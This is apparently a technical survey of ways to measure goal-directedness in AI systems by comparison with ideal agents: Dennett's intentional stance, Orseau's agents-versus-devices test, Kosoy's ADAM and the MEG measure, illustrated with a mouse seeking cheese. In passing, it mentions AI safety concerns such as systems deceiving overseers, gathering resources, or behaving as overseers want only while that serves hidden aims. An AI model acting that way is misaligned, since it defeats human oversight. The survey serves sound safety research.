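# Measuring Goal-Directedness by Comparison with Ideal Agents

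## What it means to compare a system with an ideal agent

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. The system may be an animal, a thermostat, a chess program or a large language model. Over the past decade researchers, most of them in artificial intelligence, have proposed several ways to quantify it. Many of these methods compare the system with an ideal agent, which pursues some goal as well as possible or nearly so. The researcher works out what the ideal agent would do in the system's place, then scores the system by how closely its behaviour matches.

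Philosophers of science had earlier tried to define goal-directedness from behaviour, without an ideal agent. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) traces this effort to the 1940s, when thermostats and heat-seeking missiles made it natural to talk about the goals of machines. On the accounts of that period, a system is directed at an outcome if its behaviour is plastic (it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and persistent (it compensates for disturbances along the way). A falcon chasing its prey across a field easily meets both conditions. The accounts have trouble with systems that fail to reach their goals. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour doesn't settle whether it is after a mouse or a bird. A machine that overshoots its target every time never shows the success that these accounts rely on. Comparison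 with an ideal agent handles the machine better, since a system can partly match the ideal, but it doesn't resolve the cat's case, because several goals may still fit the same behaviour.

People want to measure goal-directedness for two reasons. The first is that predicting a system's behaviour from its goals often takes less effort than predicting it from how the system works. The second is safety. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a line of thought on which advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". If those outcomes are not the ones its makers intended, the system's persistence and skill make things worse. This is much less of a worry for a system that doesn't consistently pursue anything, so it matters how far a given system pursues goals. *A Behavioural and Representational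 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

### A mouse and some cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that starts at the centre of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and away from it the other 20%.

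The standard model for a situation like this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The mouse has two starting states (cheese left, cheese right) and two actions. The transitions are certain, because a move towards the cheese always gets it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The mouse's policy is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and to the other side with probability 0.2.

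A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent would prefer. (When the numbers arrive step by step during a longer task, researchers call it a reward function.) MacDermott and colleagues give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A policy's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For this mouse, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Here, it goes to the cheese every time and has an expected utility of 1.

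An expected utility of 0.6 means little on its own because it depends on the scale. If finding the cheese is worth 10 and not finding it is worth 0, the same mouse has an expected utility of 8. Its position between two reference points, the optimal policy and a policy with no aim, is the same on both scales. The usual choice for the aimless policy is to pick actions uniformly at random. A random mouse finds the cheese half the time, so it gets 0 on the first scale and 5 on the second. The mouse that finds it 80% of the time is 0.6 of the way from random to optimal on both scales (0.6 out of 1 on the first, 3 out of 5 on the second).

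| Policy | Chance of cheese | Expected utility | Share of the way from random to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0% | −1 | −1 |

This kind of score depends on both the policy and the goal. The mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, but when the goal is to reach the cheese, it scores the same as a coin flip. If the goal is instead to end up on the left, that mouse scores 1. The 80% mouse then drops to 0, because the cheese is on the left half the time and so the mouse goes left half the time.

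### What goes into a score

Every such measure has four parts: the observed behaviour, a set of candidate goals, an ideal agent for each goal, and a baseline that sets the zero point of the scale. Much of the disagreement between the proposals is about how to specify these parts.

We know the mouse's whole policy, but for a real system we have only a finite record of what it did. MacDermott and colleagues show that an average over recorded runs can be used in place of the policy in their measure. The set of candidate goals may contain a single member, such as cheese, or a large family. Their example of the second case is a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence its users' preferences, without knowing in which direction. One then searches the family and keeps the goal that fits best, though a larger family makes it easier to find a fit.

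Ideal agents differ in whether they always take the best action. Arghal and colleagues put a language model on a grid with walls, compute the shortest route to a goal square, and report, among other things, the fraction of the model's moves that are optimal. The mouse scores 0.8 on this measure. But a strict maximiser is a poor prediction of the mouse's behaviour, because it assigns zero probability to any move away from the cheese and the first such move refutes it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use soft-optimal policies, which favour better actions without always taking the best.

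How good a score of 0.8 is depends on the baseline. Choosing at random gets 0.5 when one of two directions is right, and 0.25 when one of four is. Designers also have to decide how to treat scores below zero, where a system does worse than the baseline. A mouse that always runs away from cheese is either very bad at pursuing it or very good at avoiding it, and the second interpretation seems more natural.

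### The intentional stance

The usual justification for treating resemblance to an ideal agent as evidence of a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. The player could trace the physical processes in the machine (the physical stance), or follow its program on the assumption that everything works as designed (the design stance). Neither works in practice against a good chess program, so the player instead assumes that the computer will make the best move, given the rules and the aim of winning (the intentional stance). Dennett also describes a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing about its training.

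Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the procedure informally. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, then works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as evidence comes in. The measures formalize this procedure by using a policy computed from a utility function as the prediction and a number to express how well it fits the system's behavior.

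The intentional stance is very permissive. Dennett applies it to clams and thermostats, and recalls an electrician's explanation that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second best. According to his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system that this strategy predicts and explains is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

Dennett argues that the choice to adopt the intentional stance is free, but its success or failure is an objective fact. He is replying to the objection that the stance is useful only to people who don't know how a system works, since engineers who understand a thermostat have no need to attribute desires to it. In a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, Martians understand physics so well that they can predict every human movement particle by particle, which raises the question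 of whether humans would have beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view. Dennett responds that Martians who predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

Dennett's answer is reasonable, but people sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, asks whether statements that attribute a goal to an organism are literally true and, if not, whether they are a bias that science should drop or a useful heuristic. Good predictions are enough to show that such statements are useful. Whether they show more depends partly on how far the predictions' success comes from the observer's choice of description. Dennett also doesn't specify how good the predictions must be, or what they should be compared with, so anyone who builds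 a measure has to decide both.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The main danger is choosing a goal to fit behaviour we already know about, which Dennett illustrated with the lectern in a lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects the attribution because it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that the lectern would not move.

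*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) states the trivial-utility problem in its general form. For any policy that fixes one action for every history (everything that has happened so far), we can define a utility U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises U perfectly, because it receives 1 at every step and any departure from it receives less. This works for a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A", and even an agent that follows a table of actions filled in at random.

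The mouse can also be made to look ideal by the choice of utility function. If it runs ten trials and strays from the cheese on the third and seventh, a utility function that rewards exactly the turns it took, including those two, gives it a perfect score of ten, while a random mouse would average five. Subtracting a random baseline therefore does not solve the problem. It does rule out a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, because every policy maximises that function, including the random one, so no policy can beat the baseline. The theorems that link consistent choice to expected utility do not help either, because consistency rules out almost no behaviour once whole histories count as outcomes.

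There are three ways out, and each has a price.

One can restrict what utility may depend on. If it depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, and its scale and zero point are arbitrary, then the mouse has three possible goals: to get the cheese, to avoid it, or neither. None of these goals favors straying on the third and seventh trials over the others. But someone has to choose which outcomes count. Shah adds that utility over snapshots of the world cannot capture everything of interest, and that nothing guarantees an AI system's utility will take that form. For example, it would exclude an agent that cared about how it got the cheese.

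Another way is to penalise complicated utility functions. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez (2019) accepts Shah's argument but asks whether it is a good idea to model a thing as maximising utility, rather than whether it is possible. A utility function that rewards the mouse's actual turns needs a new entry for every trial, while "cheese is good" stays the same length. Simplicity is not enough, though, because "twitching is good" is also very short. The twitching robot is ruled out because "it twitches" is even shorter and predicts its behaviour just as well, so the utility function must also be compared with a description that doesn't mention goals.

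One can also fix the goal in advance, as Arghal and colleagues do when they instruct their model to reach a particular square. This prevents anyone from tailoring the goal to the behaviour afterwards. But a low score shows only that the system pursues *that* goal weakly, as with the mouse that always goes left. They point out that a high score is also inconclusive, because a system with other aims may behave as its overseers want for as long as that serves those aims.

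### Five tests for a measure

Psychologists, philosophers and AI safety researchers define goal-directedness differently, but five expectations recur in their writing, and each can serve as a test.

1. Restricted goals: not every utility function may count as a goal. The goals must come from a narrower set, or be something else altogether, such as goals framed in the system's own concepts.
2. Explanatory value: a definition should provide a way to explain behaviour by goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict it compared with a purely mechanical one.
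3. Generalisation: more goal-directed systems should adapt their behaviour better when the environment changes.
4. Far-sightedness: the timescale of the goals should lengthen as goal-directedness increases.
5. The link with competence: being able to reach the goal at all should matter only up to a minimum, while efficiency in moving towards it should rise with goal-directedness.

These criteria are not equally well supported. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the feared behaviour, such as gathering resources or deceiving overseers, pays off only later. Dennett, by contrast, counts a thermostat as an intentional system even though it doesn't plan. Generalisation has the longest history. Psychologists have used it for decades to tell goals from habits, and it is close to the plasticity and persistence described in older philosophical accounts. Some AI safety researchers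 distrust collecting intuitions as a method. They would rather look for a definition under which the arguments about AI risk succeed and, if there is none, conclude that the arguments fail.

The mouse example cannot show generalisation or far-sightedness, since the mouse makes only one move in one setting. Testing for those would require putting the cheese behind a barrier or making the mouse wait for it. The example does show why competence is hard to interpret. An 80% record fits a mouse that always heads for where it thinks the cheese is but gets the side wrong one time in five, and it fits equally well a mouse that always knows where the cheese is but wanders off one time in five. Dennett remarked that when a prediction from the intentional stance fails, people first suspect that the agent lacked some information, and only later doubt its rationality. They would therefore favour the first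 explanation, but the two policies are identical, so any score computed from the policy alone must be the same for both mice.

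## Inferring a utility function and asking whether it shortens the description

An observer can guard against contrived utility functions by penalizing long ones and by checking whether a description without goals is shorter. Two proposed measures include these checks. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than a mechanism that merely reacts. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the policies that serve it well.

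The idea behind both is older. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, imagines one person sending another a message about a system's behaviour. Stating the system's goal and how well it achieves it takes up part of the message, but the recipient can then predict much of the rest. Attributing a goal is worthwhile if it shortens the whole message and no description without goals is shorter still. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, as does the twitching robot.

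Suppose the mouse makes ten moves, eight of them towards the cheese, and the recipient knows where the cheese was each time. A recipient who expects random moves needs one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per move, or 10 bits in all. A recipient who expects the mouse to go towards the cheese 80% of the time can use a code with shorter labels for the likelier moves, which reduces the total to −log₂(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) = 7.22 bits. This saves 2.78 bits, or about 0.28 per move. If it takes 20 bits to explain that the mouse seeks cheese with 80% reliability, including the explanation shortens the full description only after about 72 moves.

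### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's essay also proposes a measure of how much a system achieves, which he calls optimisation power. The observer ranks the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result scores 2 bits. If some outcomes are likelier than others by default, the observer uses the default probability of doing at least this well instead of the fraction.

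For the mouse, getting the cheese is worth 1 bit, since a random mouse gets it half the time. Missing it is worth 0 bits, since every outcome is at least that good. The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time therefore averages 0.8 bits, but the random mouse still averages 0.5 bits despite having no aim.

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a follow-up, lists properties that such a measure ought to have. For example, it should be zero when expected utility hasn't changed, increase when expected utility increases, and not depend on the scale of the utility function. Yudkowsky's measure fails some of these tests. But the paper also proves that any measure meeting all six of its formal requirements is just expected utility, rescaled and shifted. It describes an alternative from Scott Garrabrant that drops one of them, the requirement that a gamble's score be the average of its outcomes' scores.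 Garrabrant finds the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the system did, and measures that change by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default (the extra bits per event needed when using a code designed for the default). On this measure, the random mouse scores 0 and the 80% mouse scores 0.28 bits, the same number of bits it saves per move in the message.

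A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a different objection, that optimisation power resembles a p-value. A random mouse would get the cheese at least eight times out of ten with probability 56/1024, or about 5.5%, but this has to be compared with the probability that a mouse with a goal would get the same result. If every optimiser produced at least 100 bits of optimisation, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimiser, even though it would happen by luck only once in 1,024 tries.

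### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. Described as a device, the system is a rule that turns the history of inputs and outputs directly into probabilities for the next output. Described as an agent, it is a policy that comes from a utility function and a model of the environment. They ask which description accounts for the system's behaviour more economically.

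Three informal examples compare describing a system as a device with describing it as an agent. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, reacts to board positions and can play well without searching ahead. It is simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

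To make this precise, they average over everything the system might be. Each possible device *d* assigns some probability to the outputs, given the inputs, and has a prior weight *w*. The likelihood of the record under the device hypothesis is

D = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, device d).

In the most general version, the weight is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the device, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a variant of the Solomonoff prior, which assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to shorter ones.

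The likelihood under the agent hypothesis has the same form, with a sum over utility functions *u*:

A = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | inputs, agent with utility function u).

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues use epsilon-greedy policies, which choose among the best actions with probability 1 − ε and among the rest with probability ε. If *k* of the *n* available actions are best, each of those has probability (1 − ε)/k and each of the others ε/(n − k). Since ε is unknown, they average over all values from 0 to 1. When exactly one of two actions is best at each step, and the system takes it *m* times in *T* steps, the result is

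1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose *m* steps out of *T*. With more actions, there is a further factor of 1/k for each step where the system took a best action and 1/(n − k) for each step where it didn't.

Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule (which updates a probability in light of evidence) gives

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

### The mouse as agent and as device

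The simplest comparison has one agent, which seeks the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time, and one device, which moves at random. A particular sequence of ten moves with eight towards the cheese has likelihood 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 under the agent and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 under the device. The ratio is about 6.9, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.87.

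That calculation assumes we know the mouse's error rate. If we average over ε instead, the agent's likelihood falls to 1/(11 × 45) = 0.0020 and the probability of "agent" to 0.67. But an agent that wants to *avoid* cheese and does the wrong thing 80% of the time behaves exactly like this mouse. Because the average includes values of ε above one half, seeking and avoiding cheese have the same likelihood, 0.0020. The result is therefore evidence that cheese matters to the mouse, but it doesn't show whether the mouse wants to reach it or avoid it. Restricting ε to values below one half would fix this.

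The choice of devices matters more. "Move towards the smell, with 20% errors" is a valid device, and it makes the same predictions as the 80% cheese-seeker. The table keeps that agent fixed and varies the devices.

| Devices the observer allows | Likelihood of the record as a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.00098 | 0.87 |
| Random movement and the smell rule, equally weighted | 0.0038 | 0.64 |
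| The smell rule | 0.0067 | 0.50 |

More data doesn't help distinguish the cheese-seeker from the smell rule. After 100 moves, 80 of them towards the cheese, the first row would be almost exactly 1. The second would approach two thirds and stay there, because the two hypotheses fit every further move equally well and differ only in their prior weights. With weights of 2^(−ℓ), the ratio between them depends only on the lengths of the descriptions "wants cheese" and "goes towards the smell", which are about equally long for a mouse in an empty grid.

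The goal does shorten the description if the device has to learn each reaction separately. Suppose the cheese was on each side five times, and the mouse went the wrong way once on each side. A device with separate entries for "smell on the left" and "smell on the right", each with its own unknown error rate, has a likelihood of 1/900. The agent, with a single unknown error rate, has a likelihood of 1/495, so the probability of "agent" is 0.65. "Towards the cheese" covers both cases, and its advantage grows with the number of situations.

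### Balloons in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that they could move along any path around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis had four equally likely goals, one for each balloon, and the researchers computed the best moves towards each. The devices could respond only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, which gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. Neither hypothesis used the general simplicity prior.

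The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the likelihoods differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
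| Towards one balloon, then to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Most of these results are what one would hope for, since circling and wall-following look like reactions and going to a balloon looks like pursuit. Strangely, though, the odds in favour of "agent" are higher for the triangle that takes nearly twice as long as necessary to reach its balloon (about 98,000 to 1) than for the one that goes straight to its own (about 940 to 1). Orseau and colleagues explain that the slower triangle's blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detour.

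The posterior probability also needs careful interpretation because it expresses confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. A mouse that goes to the cheese ten times out of ten has odds of 1,024 to 1 over random movement when compared with a perfect cheese-seeker. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, watched for 100 moves, has odds of about 235 million to 1, even though it is clearly worse at pursuing cheese. Measuring the *degree* of goal-directedness would require dividing by the length of the record or using some other score.

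The result for the path that changes direction depends heavily on which agents the observer allows. The 30.30 in the table comes from a model in which an agent can switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step *t*. Without switching, the agent's figure is 92.14, far worse than the device's 64.49, so the same path goes from clearly an agent to clearly a device. The random path has a 0.92 probability of being a device, although a fair four-way choice at each step would have scored 138.6, better than both hypotheses. Because the method compares only "agent" and "device", one of them can get a high probability even when neither describes the path well.

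The comparison also favored the agents, which had a map and the solution to the planning problem, while the devices could sense only one cell ahead. A device that could sense the direction of the magenta balloon would be the same as the earlier smell rule, and would presumably have done much better on the straight path.

### A planner hidden among the devices

If every computable device is allowed and weighted by a simplicity prior, an agent description can beat a device description by only a bounded amount, as Orseau and colleagues point out. One computable device is an interpreter, a program that takes a utility function, works out the best policy and follows it. Any agent can therefore be written as a device by combining the interpreter with the agent's utility function. The interpreter has a fixed length, so this adds at most a fixed number of bits to the description, however sophisticated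 the agent is. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the weight of the device version is smaller by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This factor is enormous, but it is constant and doesn't depend on how strongly the system pursues its goal.

The paper suggests replacing the Solomonoff prior with the speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This gives less prior weight to devices that contain a planner. But the agents' planning time is still not penalised, so almost anything might now look like an agent. To compensate, the paper proposes penalising utility functions twice as heavily, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) in place of 2^(−ℓ). The paper offers the factor of two only as an example and doesn't derive it, and how heavily to penalise planning was still an open question.

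### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy reached the same difficulty by a different argument. If the measure of complexity ignores the computation needed for planning, a policy that is optimal for some utility function and prior (here, the agent's initial beliefs about its environment) can't be much more complex than the two together. This is because "do whatever is best for this utility function, given this prior" describes the policy and is only a fixed number of bits longer than the utility function and prior. Such a policy therefore fails the natural test for a goal, which is whether the policy is much more complex than the utility function and prior that explain it.

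Description length does not account for the knowledge an agent needs to act well in limited time. In chess, for example, a tiny program can recognise checkmate, and a few more lines will tell it to search every possible continuation and pick the best move, but no computer could finish that search. A program that plays well in a few seconds needs a great deal of stored knowledge.

Kosoy's first solution was to include computation in the measure of complexity. The complexity C of a policy combines the length of the program that builds it, the time and memory needed to build it, and the time and memory it needs to act. Times enter as logarithms, and the observer chooses how heavily each resource counts. For a learned system, building means training. Suppose a chess network occupies a gigabyte but 50 kilobytes of code can train it from scratch. If training counts for nothing, the network's complexity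 is about 50 kilobytes. If training counts heavily enough, writing the whole network into the program may give a lower complexity than training it.

With this notion of complexity, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some utility function U and some prior such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + (complexity of the prior) + g.

Because the definition covers every policy, a policy can't raise its score by being needlessly complicated. A shorter policy with the same expected utility would bring the score back down, so the score depends on how hard it is to achieve that expected utility by any means.

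By this standard the 80% mouse scores about zero, because if the goal is cheese, a policy that always moves towards the smell does better and is about as short as the goal itself. The perfect mouse also scores about zero. Policies earn no credit under Kosoy's measure for pursuing a goal that is easy to achieve, so it partly measures the difficulty of the task. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but it fits less well with the usual meaning of goal-directedness, since a simple animal can be single-minded about a simple goal.

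Kosoy later realised that it's possible to ignore how much computation a policy uses by taking the Solomonoff prior as the agent's beliefs. Each hypothesis in that prior is computable but the prior as a whole is not, so there may be no program that follows the best policy. Doing better and better may require longer and longer programs, and the gap between the description lengths of the policy and the goal has no fixed limit. The best policy in this setting is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which updates the Solomonoff prior on what it observes and maximises expected reward.

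*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* develops this version under the name Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM):

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

K is description complexity. M is a universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, and determines which hypotheses are simple under the prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ with at least as much expected utility as π, and "sup" means the largest value that the bracketed expression reaches or approaches. If a goal and a language take 1,000 bits to specify, and the shortest program that does at least as well as π takes 50,000 bits, then g is at least 49,000 bits.

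AIXI's score is infinite. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, but each policy's score is at most roughly its own description complexity. Kosoy therefore interprets g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

### The choice of programming language

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed a scale with AIXI at the top. Their score is the reward a system collects across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. It measures general competence, so a mouse that was good only at finding cheese would score badly. The environment supplies the reward, so the score doesn't require inferring what the system wants. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score can be computed only in the limit, which makes it difficult to turn into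 a practical test.

It also depends heavily on the choice of language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This is tolerable for description complexity, because switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no similar guarantee is possible for AIXI. With a perverse language, AIXI may assign high probability to every action but one leading to an inescapable hell, and so repeat that one action forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a change of prior can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

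Kosoy's measure avoids this by including the language in the search. An observer may explain a policy with an eccentric language M, but the length of M's description counts against the explanation, so changing the reference language changes g by at most a constant. This improves on universal intelligence, at least for policies with very large scores. It doesn't help with the mouse, because the description of the mouse's whole policy may be shorter than the constant.

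### Contrived rewards

When Kosoy presented the first version, a reader objected to it using the trivial utility function, which rewards exactly what a deterministic policy does. A short program that always chooses the rewarded action reproduces the policy from this function. The reader concluded that the policy's complexity, C(π), can exceed the utility function's complexity, C(U), by at most a few bits, and that the measure would have to use those bits to distinguish goal-directed policies from others.

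Kosoy answered that this is true of the contrived reward, and is why that reward is excluded. Its C(U) is about equal to C(π), so it gives a g of about 0. A policy gets a high score only if some *other* reward function explains it and is far simpler than the policy. The wrapper doesn't work for those simpler rewards. A reward for checkmate doesn't specify which move to make now, and working that out takes most of the computation.

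The twitching robot and a table of random actions should both score close to zero. The robot has a short utility function, but its policy is equally short. The table has a long policy, but most likely only long utility functions fit it. Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that no short randomised program will produce policies with high scores on average.

Kosoy also uses the contrast between simple and contrived goals to answer a well-known argument that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its irrationality. If a policy scores highly, the obvious candidates for its utility function are those that give it that score, or nearly so. Kosoy conjectured that, at least for a perfect agent, this utility function would be essentially unique, meaning that any two computable utility functions with the same AIXI policy would agree locally, up to scale and a constant. In the comments,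 a reader asked about changing the utility of outcomes far from anything the agent does, such as giving a weird Go position a value of −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated, because setting utility to zero after an action the agent never takes leaves its best policy unchanged. Another reader then gave a counterexample to a modified version, in which always taking the same action is optimal for two utility functions that are not locally equivalent. That policy is very simple, so it doesn't have the infinite score that Kosoy had in mind, and some other version of the conjecture may still hold.

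### Brute force and other open problems

The most damaging objection to the version that ignores how much computation a program uses is that explicit optimisers are short programs. Consider a program that approximates AIXI for some utility function, with a parameter *n* that sets how thorough the approximation is. A few symbols can specify a very large *n*, for instance by using the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. The program would then be an extremely powerful optimiser but only slightly longer than its utility function. A commenter on Kosoy's article argued, without a full proof, that such a program's g could be quite low.

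If this is right, every weaker optimiser of the same utility function would also have a low score for that goal, because the definition looks for the shortest policy that does *at least* as well. Those optimisers would plausibly include anything people can build. Kosoy accepted the point, and expects the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to take computing resources into account again.

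Even the toy model can't be evaluated, because it requires a maximum over all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, as Xu and Rivera (2024) observe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Expected utility under the Solomonoff prior isn't computable either, as Kosoy pointed out to a reader who suggested finding the best small policy by trying them all. Several basic questions were open when the article appeared, including how closely spaced the possible scores are and whether policies with a limited number of internal states can come close to the upper bound on their scores. Kosoy's later review of the research programme reports progress in other areas, including a way to account for running time, but no results about this measure.

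Simon McGregor, one of Orseau's co-authors, has continued to work on the intentional stance with Nathaniel Virgo and others. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is about attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a coinductive approach, a mathematical way of treating processes that never end.

For a large language model, the approach of Orseau and colleagues is the more usable of the two, but it is hard to tell from the gridworld how well it would work. An observer would need a list of candidate goals, a way to compute near-optimal behaviour for each in an environment made of text, and a decision about which devices to allow. The language model's version of the smell rule is "Continue the text as the training data would". This rule doesn't mention any goal of the model's own, and it is short if the description of the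 data isn't counted in its length. To justify its own length, a goal would have to predict the model's behaviour better than this rule does. It might well do so for a model that has learned through trial and error to complete long tasks, since such a model keeps working towards the same result when its usual method fails. But the result of the comparison would depend on how much the observer counts the data, the training and the planning towards each description's complexity, and neither proposal gives a principled way to decide this for a real model.

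Other researchers have made the problem easier by dropping description complexity. MacDermott and colleagues keep the gain in prediction in their measure, MEG, and leave the observer to choose a suitable family of goals. Xu and Rivera still prefer simple goals, but they measure simplicity by counting the states or transitions that carry a reward.

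## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming the system has a certain goal. The observer chooses a utility function, works out how an agent pursuing it would probably act, and compares that prediction with random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues based the measure on Dennett's intentional stance and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024.

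The prediction has to allow for the agent's mistakes. Orseau and colleagues let their agents err at a fixed rate, which makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a harmless one. MacDermott and colleagues instead derive the pattern of mistakes from a principle used in inverse reinforcement learning.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. It suits tasks such as driving, which people can do easily but would struggle to write a reward function for. The main difficulty, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Some differ only in scale, which never changes the best policy, and others differ in situations the demonstrator never met.

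Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method is a popular way to choose among the reward functions that could explain a demonstrator's behaviour. The observer lists some features of the task, such as the distance travelled or the amount of cheese eaten, and looks for a policy that matches the demonstrator's average on every feature but is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy measures this randomness, and is log 2 for a fair choice between two actions and 0 for a certain choice. The weights that the method gives the features define the reward function.

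The method chooses the most random policy consistent with the data because any extra regularity would be an assumption that the data don't support. Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification from game theory: if an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, predicting with the highest-entropy one keeps the expected loss as low as possible. "Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the agent knew when it acted. Chance events in the environment don't count, because including them would make the method favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, which make the whole history more random.

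Ziebart's method identifies a goal. It doesn't give the strength with which a system pursues that goal, which is what MEG is for.

### One ideal agent for each level of competence

MacDermott and colleagues start from a utility function instead of a list of features. For each attainable level of expected utility, from the worst to the best, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This produces a family of ideal agents that share a goal but differ in competence. The comparison requires the whole family, rather than only the most competent agent, because a system can have a goal and pursue it badly.

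In an MDP, each level has exactly one most random policy, and it is soft-optimal. For a single choice, the probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s)),

where EU is expected utility and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β does the work of the utility level. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, better actions become more likely, and in the limit the agent takes only the best ones, choosing at random among ties. Negative values favour worse actions.

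MEG is the gain in predictive accuracy from the best-fitting member of the family:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is an average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm is close to zero when the ideal agent was likely to do what the system did, and very negative when the ideal agent was unlikely to. The second is the value a random guesser would get. With natural logarithms the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

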